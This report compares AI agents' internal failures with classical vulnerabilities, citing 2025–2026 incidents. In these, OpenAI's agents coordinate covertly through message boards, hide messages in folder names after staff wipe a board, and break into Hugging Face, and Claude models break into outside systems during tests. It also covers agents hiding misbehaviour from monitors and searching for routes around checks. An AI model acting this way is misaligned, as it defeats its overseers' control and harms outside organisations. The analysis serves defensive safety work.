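People can act on alarms, but agents can produce more decisions than people can properly examine. Reviewers who face constant requests start approving them by reflex and may eventually lose the skills to judge the work. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person's load, sending people only high-impact or unusual cases, and planting known errors in the queue. If the company's clerks catch 45 of 50 planted errors in a quiet week but only 30 during the month-end rush, the company knows it needs more clerks or a slower system at busy times.

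Using monitors' scores in training creates a further problem. An agent can raise its score by behaving well or by hiding bad behaviour from the monitor, and training may reward both. Scores could then improve while behaviour does not, and the monitor would be little help in detecting this. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping safety monitors' scores and the content of messages between agents out of any reward or training signal. Developers lose a convenient way to correct bad behaviour, but the monitors remain more reliable for detecting it.

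### Recovering from it

When something goes wrong, operators first need to stop the agents. If they stop only the orchestrator, the agents it started may keep running with no one in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown order down to every such agent and giving each one a time limit in case the order never arrives. Operators should also be able to withdraw an agent's access in the middle of a task.

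The company then has to undo the damage. It can save the state of its agents at intervals and return to the last version it knows to be good. This works for the agents' shared memory but not for a payment that has left the bank. Holding payments until the evening would give the company a few hours to cancel them, though it would pay some suppliers later.

In their survey, Yang and colleagues identify recovery as one of the main gaps, tested less directly than prevention or containment. They warn that "containment is not recovery". Removing the source of a problem leaves its effects in memories, files, credentials and newly created agents. To recover, a company has to find all of these, withdraw any access that agents inherited, repair the records and confirm that the protected property holds again.

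Yang and colleagues mainly surveyed defences against attackers, but recovery may be even harder after an internal failure. Investigators can't start with what an intruder touched, as they could after an intrusion, and a legitimate agent's bad entries look like its good ones.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village in mid-2025. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked another agent, running on Claude Sonnet, to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The agents ran on models from different companies, so model diversity did not prevent the mistake.

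Telling the agents the truth failed because the file and their own stored memories kept supporting the false belief. Recovery would have required correcting both, and would have been easier if each shared file had included a record of who created it and on what evidence. In the invoice system, such a record would let the company find every payment and summary that relied on a misread amount, instead of rechecking everything the agents had written.

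### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident covers all four purposes.

- **Security:** Agents on high-risk tasks may no longer reach the internet, whether directly or through another service. They run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services they can reach, and is developing tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly.
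- **Monitoring:** OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding, to training and evaluations. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Tools under development would let them halt every run of a particular task or type of agent.
- **Alignment:** Training will include more examples of unauthorised access and of interactions between agents, so that models learn to resist messages from unverified channels. OpenAI will also set thresholds for intervening in a training run, and test models that it never intends to release.
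- **Incident response:** A single procedure will specify which teams respond and who may pause work. The behaviours that trigger it will include unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Uncertainty is now a reason to stop, whereas in June responders let the test continue. The pause could come about an hour after the monitor flags a problem, but the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The rule could therefore have prevented much of the damage, provided the monitor noticed the activity.

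Most of the security measures come from classical practice, but the new trigger for unauthorised coordination applies even when no agent has broken into anything. It would have covered the first message board in May. OpenAI was still developing several of the measures when it published the plan. It claims the new monitoring would have caught the agents, but it already understood the incident when it made that claim.

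OpenAI also calls for several independent controls for each security goal, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. Making the controls independent is the hard part. Two network controls that rely on the same faulty list of approved destinations would fail together, and so can two verifiers that use the same model.

### Who can act?

A company can use all of these safeguards only if it controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under an agreed set of rules, for example in a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs the whole.

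The table applies these tiers to the invoice company.

| Tier | Basis for trust | What the company can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | It knows where every agent came from | Stop any agent, read every log and correct every record | Little, apart from help from its suppliers of models and software |
| Federated | The shared rules and whoever administers them | Limit, monitor and stop its own agents | Common message formats, shared logs and the power to suspend another member's agent |
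| Open | Verification, or none at all | Check every claim from outside and limit what each exchange can do | Common standards for identifying agents and tracing them to a responsible owner |

In a federation, each member can protect itself, but no member can repair the whole system alone. If a supplier's agent sends the same invoice twice, the company can reject the second copy, but only the supplier can correct the agent, unless the shared rules give somebody else that power. In an open environment, the company may not even know whom to contact. Reid and colleagues say that some of the risks are not the responsibility of any existing actor. They describe these gaps for policymakers but do not recommend particular policies.

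A company can also misjudge its tier. Suppose the executor emails suppliers questions about invoices, and one supplier starts using its own agent to reply. The company has changed nothing, but its system now includes an agent it can't inspect or stop.

The Hugging Face attack crossed such a boundary. OpenAI could have stopped every agent involved but did not know about the attack. Hugging Face knew but could only defend its own systems.

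## Are internal failures as serious as classical vulnerabilities?

A company that can afford one more safeguard must choose between stopping attackers and catching its own agents' mistakes. Attackers rely on classical vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let people do things they should not be able to do. Security teams have recorded and ranked these flaws for decades, but no widely used scheme ranks internal failures alongside them, so the company has no standard way to compare the two.

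### Counting and scoring

When researchers find a flaw in a software product, they can request an entry in CVE, a public list that gives each flaw its own number. Microsoft counts 99 entries published in 2025 for software related to the Model Context Protocol. A security audit of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, found 512 vulnerabilities soon after the agent's launch in January 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker run code remotely after a single click. Users can look up that number and check whether the flaw affects them. The fault that led OpenClaw to delete Yue's emails doesn't fit naturally on the list, because OpenClaw shortened a long session as its builders intended and the summary happened to omit one instruction.

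The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Some of its inputs describe the attack, such as whether the attacker needs an account or has to trick a user. Others describe damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A duplicate payment involves no attack. It would also do little damage in CVSS terms, since the records accurately show two payments, nobody has seen secret data, and the system is still running.

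OWASP has been adapting CVSS to agents. The 2025 version of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System combines a flaw's CVSS score with ratings for agent features such as autonomy and unpredictable behaviour. This helps a team rank vulnerabilities in agents, but the calculation still starts from a vulnerability.

Incident databases are more inclusive. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which lists Yue's case, covers malfunctions as well as misuse. But it draws on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear of an email disaster at Meta than of a double payment at a small firm. Many countries also require companies to disclose data breaches but not their agents' mistakes, which skews the record further. So counting entries would be a poor way to tell which kind of harm is more common.

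A single company can compare internal failures with attacks by their expected cost. The invoice company expects about two wrong payments a year from incomplete summaries, which would cost €8,000 at €4,000 each. Suppose it also expects a fraudster to take over the executors once in ten years and pay out the maximum €100,000 before anyone checks the accounts. The attack would then cost an average of €10,000 a year, slightly more than the wrong payments. But if the month-end rush raises the number of wrong payments to between five and six a year, they would cost more than €20,000, over twice as much as the attack.

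The company can run its agents thousands of times to improve its estimate for the accidents, but it can only guess how often a fraudster will succeed. Averages also hide the difference between a steady loss of €8,000 a year, which the company can plan for, and a sudden loss of €100,000, which might ruin it.

### How the two compare

| | Classical vulnerability | Internal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | An attacker can go for the most valuable target | Usually small so far, with rare exceptions |
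| Frequency | Depends on how many attackers know of the flaw and want to use it | Depends on how often agents meet the conditions that set it off |
| Detectability | A scanner can look for a known flaw | Testers may need many runs or a comparison of several agents' records |
| Repair | Usually a patch | A patch if the fault lies in the surrounding software, otherwise retraining or redesign |
| Reach | Every installation of the product | Every agent that shares the model, instructions or source |

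The worst internal failures have been as severe as a serious intrusion. Hugging Face had to respond to OpenAI's agents as it would to any skilled attacker.

Frequency is harder to compare, because even one company's figures vary widely with which transcripts it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three of the incidents, or one in 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four incidents, or one in 120 million, and nothing else as serious.

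The rate was far higher in the AISI challenge, where agents were deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's totals imply that the six other models did so in one of 79. Claude ran without its usual cyber safeguards in all of these tests, so none of the figures shows the rate in ordinary use. They also mostly concern agents acting alone, so they provide little evidence about groups.

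Internal failures can stay hidden for a long time. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Software flaws can also go unnoticed for years, but once someone has identified one, a program can check every computer for it. To find a model's tendency, testers have to run the model repeatedly in situations where the behaviour could appear. If it occurs in one run in 47,000, they need about 140,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

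AI can help people read the results, but perhaps not enough. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) quotes an investigator of the July attack who thinks the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than AI's ability to help.

How easily a company can repair a fault depends more on where the fault lies than on whether there was an attacker. Chen stopped agents from losing a rule by putting it back after every summary, and developers can distribute that fix like any other patch. A model's tendencies are harder to change, because retraining takes longer, may not work and can alter other behaviour. A group's behaviour may not come from any one component. OpenAI's agents, for instance, started another message board after staff had wiped the old one.

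Some security flaws are just as stubborn. No patch can guarantee that an agent will ignore a command hidden in an invoice.

Both kinds of problem can spread widely because software and models are easy to copy. A flaw in a popular program exists on every computer that runs it, but unless an attack spreads by itself, attackers have to exploit each computer in turn, which gives other users time to install the patch. Anderson worries that many agents could misbehave at once in a "sudden turn", leaving no time for a fix. This could happen without any hidden long-term goal if a shared situation brought out the same bad behaviour in all of them. A developer therefore couldn't rule out a sudden turn just by showing that its models have no hidden goals.

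### The case for equal weight

An attacker usually has to get into a system, learn its layout and gain more access. An agent starts with valid credentials, tools and the trust of other agents, so it can skip much of this work. It can also do serious damage within hours, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The better argument for treating internal failures as seriously as classical vulnerabilities is that agents can search for ways around a check. An ordinary bug does nothing more when a check blocks it, but an agent with a goal may try another route and keep whatever works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' break-ins, which nobody wanted, partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

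Rare gaps become much more dangerous when an agent searches for them. Suppose each possible route out of a test environment has a one in 1,000 chance of being open by mistake. An agent that happens to take one route gets out in 0.1% of runs, while one that tries 700 routes gets out about half the time. A company that planned only for random accidents would badly underestimate the risk.

However, this argument covers only some internal failures. The orchestrator that dropped a payment condition and the agents that mistook Canadian dollars for US dollars were not trying to get around a restriction, and they would not have tried to get past a fixed check. A company has more reason to treat an agent like an attacker when the agent is persistent, has powerful tools and may be unable to finish its task by legitimate means.

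### The case against

Most recorded failures have caused little more than lost work. Agents abandoned code they could not merge, spent four days looking for a contact list that did not exist, and deleted emails. People who consider internal failures as serious as classical vulnerabilities can answer that researchers mostly test agents where there is little to lose, so the losses are small partly because the agents have limited access. Agents that fail to coordinate on a text game might also fail to coordinate on hospital software. This is a reasonable forecast, but a company has to weigh it against attacks that have repeatedly caused large losses.

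Attackers also choose the worst case. Suppose the executor misreads one invoice layout, always in the supplier's favour, and that layout appears on one invoice in 10,000. A company that processes 50,000 invoices a year would overpay by accident about five times a year. A dishonest supplier who discovered the fault could use that layout on every invoice, with the largest plausible amount, then switch to another trick once the company noticed.

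Agents can also adapt. OpenAI's agents moved their messages into folder names after the package store was rebuilt. But those agents were trying to get test results, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product. An extortionist would have looked for whatever would hurt Hugging Face most to lose.

This difference may shrink if Anderson is right that rogue groups of agents will tend to end up with more ambitious goals than their members started with. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck working alone and recruit others. Within a group, ambitious goals may spread best because the agents that hold them have the most reason to seek influence. When operators shut some groups down, persistent and secretive groups are more likely to survive.

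OpenAI's agents mainly sought one another out after getting stuck, which fits the first step. But Anderson acknowledges that the group kept its unambitious goal throughout, and considers the spread of ambition within a group more speculative.

Many tests are artificial, which is another reason for caution. Researchers often build a conflict into the task, and Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off monitoring and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. Agents were also unlikely to discover the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have corrupted fewer well-behaved agents than its size suggests.

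Research on attacks is artificial too, since red teamers choose their targets and know what they are looking for. And some of the conditions behind the 2026 incidents were accidental, including the misconfiguration that connected Claude to the internet and the impossible spreadsheet task that led an OpenAI agent to probe the package store.

A team can include internal failures in a threat model and still set priorities if it ranks accidents and attacks together by the losses they could cause. Listing a failure does not commit anyone to spending money on it. The practical objection to including everything applies to an unranked list, where twenty entries on goal drift could hide the one missing password check that will lead to a company losing its data.

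A team should therefore give internal failures and attacks equal weight in its analysis, asking how its own agents could break each protected property as carefully as it asks how an attacker could. Equal weight is a poor rule for the budget, which should depend on the system. Hugging Face runs a public service that anyone can try to attack, so it should probably spend more on defending against attackers. The invoice company deals with known suppliers and makes thousands of payments, so it may lose more to mistakes than to attacks.

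### Weaknesses that cause both kinds of harm

Some safeguards help against both attacks and accidents, because an attacker can exploit a weakness that also causes accidents. Microsoft's red teamers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weak point. One method was to wear reviewers down with requests. The month-end rush could wear down the invoice company's clerks in the same way without anyone intending it.

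The red teamers also planted misleading data early in long sessions, which biased the agent's later decisions even though no single step looked suspicious. When Menon and colleagues had agents take over from a drifting model, the history of bad decisions had a similar effect on those agents. The hackers behind the GTG-1002 spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, exploited the loss of context that occurs when agents divide up a job.

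Fixing a weakness shared by internal failures and attacks helps prevent both. If the bank's software rejected any payment without a valid order number, the invoice company would avoid accidental payments for goods it never ordered. A fraudster who took over the executor would also need to find or forge an order.

An ordinary security fault can also turn an agent's bad behaviour into real harm. In Anthropic's four incidents, the operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Correct isolation would have protected the outside organisations whatever Claude did, and a more careful model might have stopped before breaking into them. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security as well as the two faults in its models' behaviour.

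Anthropic has not always given both causes the same emphasis. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. The letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The label matters because it suggests that the repair is to correct the configuration, which closes one gap but leaves a model that may behave the same way when it finds the next one.

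### How evaluators and regulators judge the danger

Developers have begun to assess some internal failures separately from attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a threat model for misalignment, which broadly means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This excludes ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model would be severely misaligned in all contexts, and expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It also warns that such context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

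*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for this threat from "very low" to "low". Anderson finds the company's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable but thinks it underestimates widespread correlated failures.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but for different reasons. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's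 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

Limited capability protects only temporarily, because developers are working to remove the limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more internal data than the earlier review. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Neither review helps the invoice company much, because it could still have frequent small losses even if the risk of catastrophe is low.

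European regulators have taken an interest in the incidents even though no human attacker caused them. In October, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

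*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned this, since both companies' agents were being tested at the time. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover the kind of testing in which the most serious known internal failures occurred.
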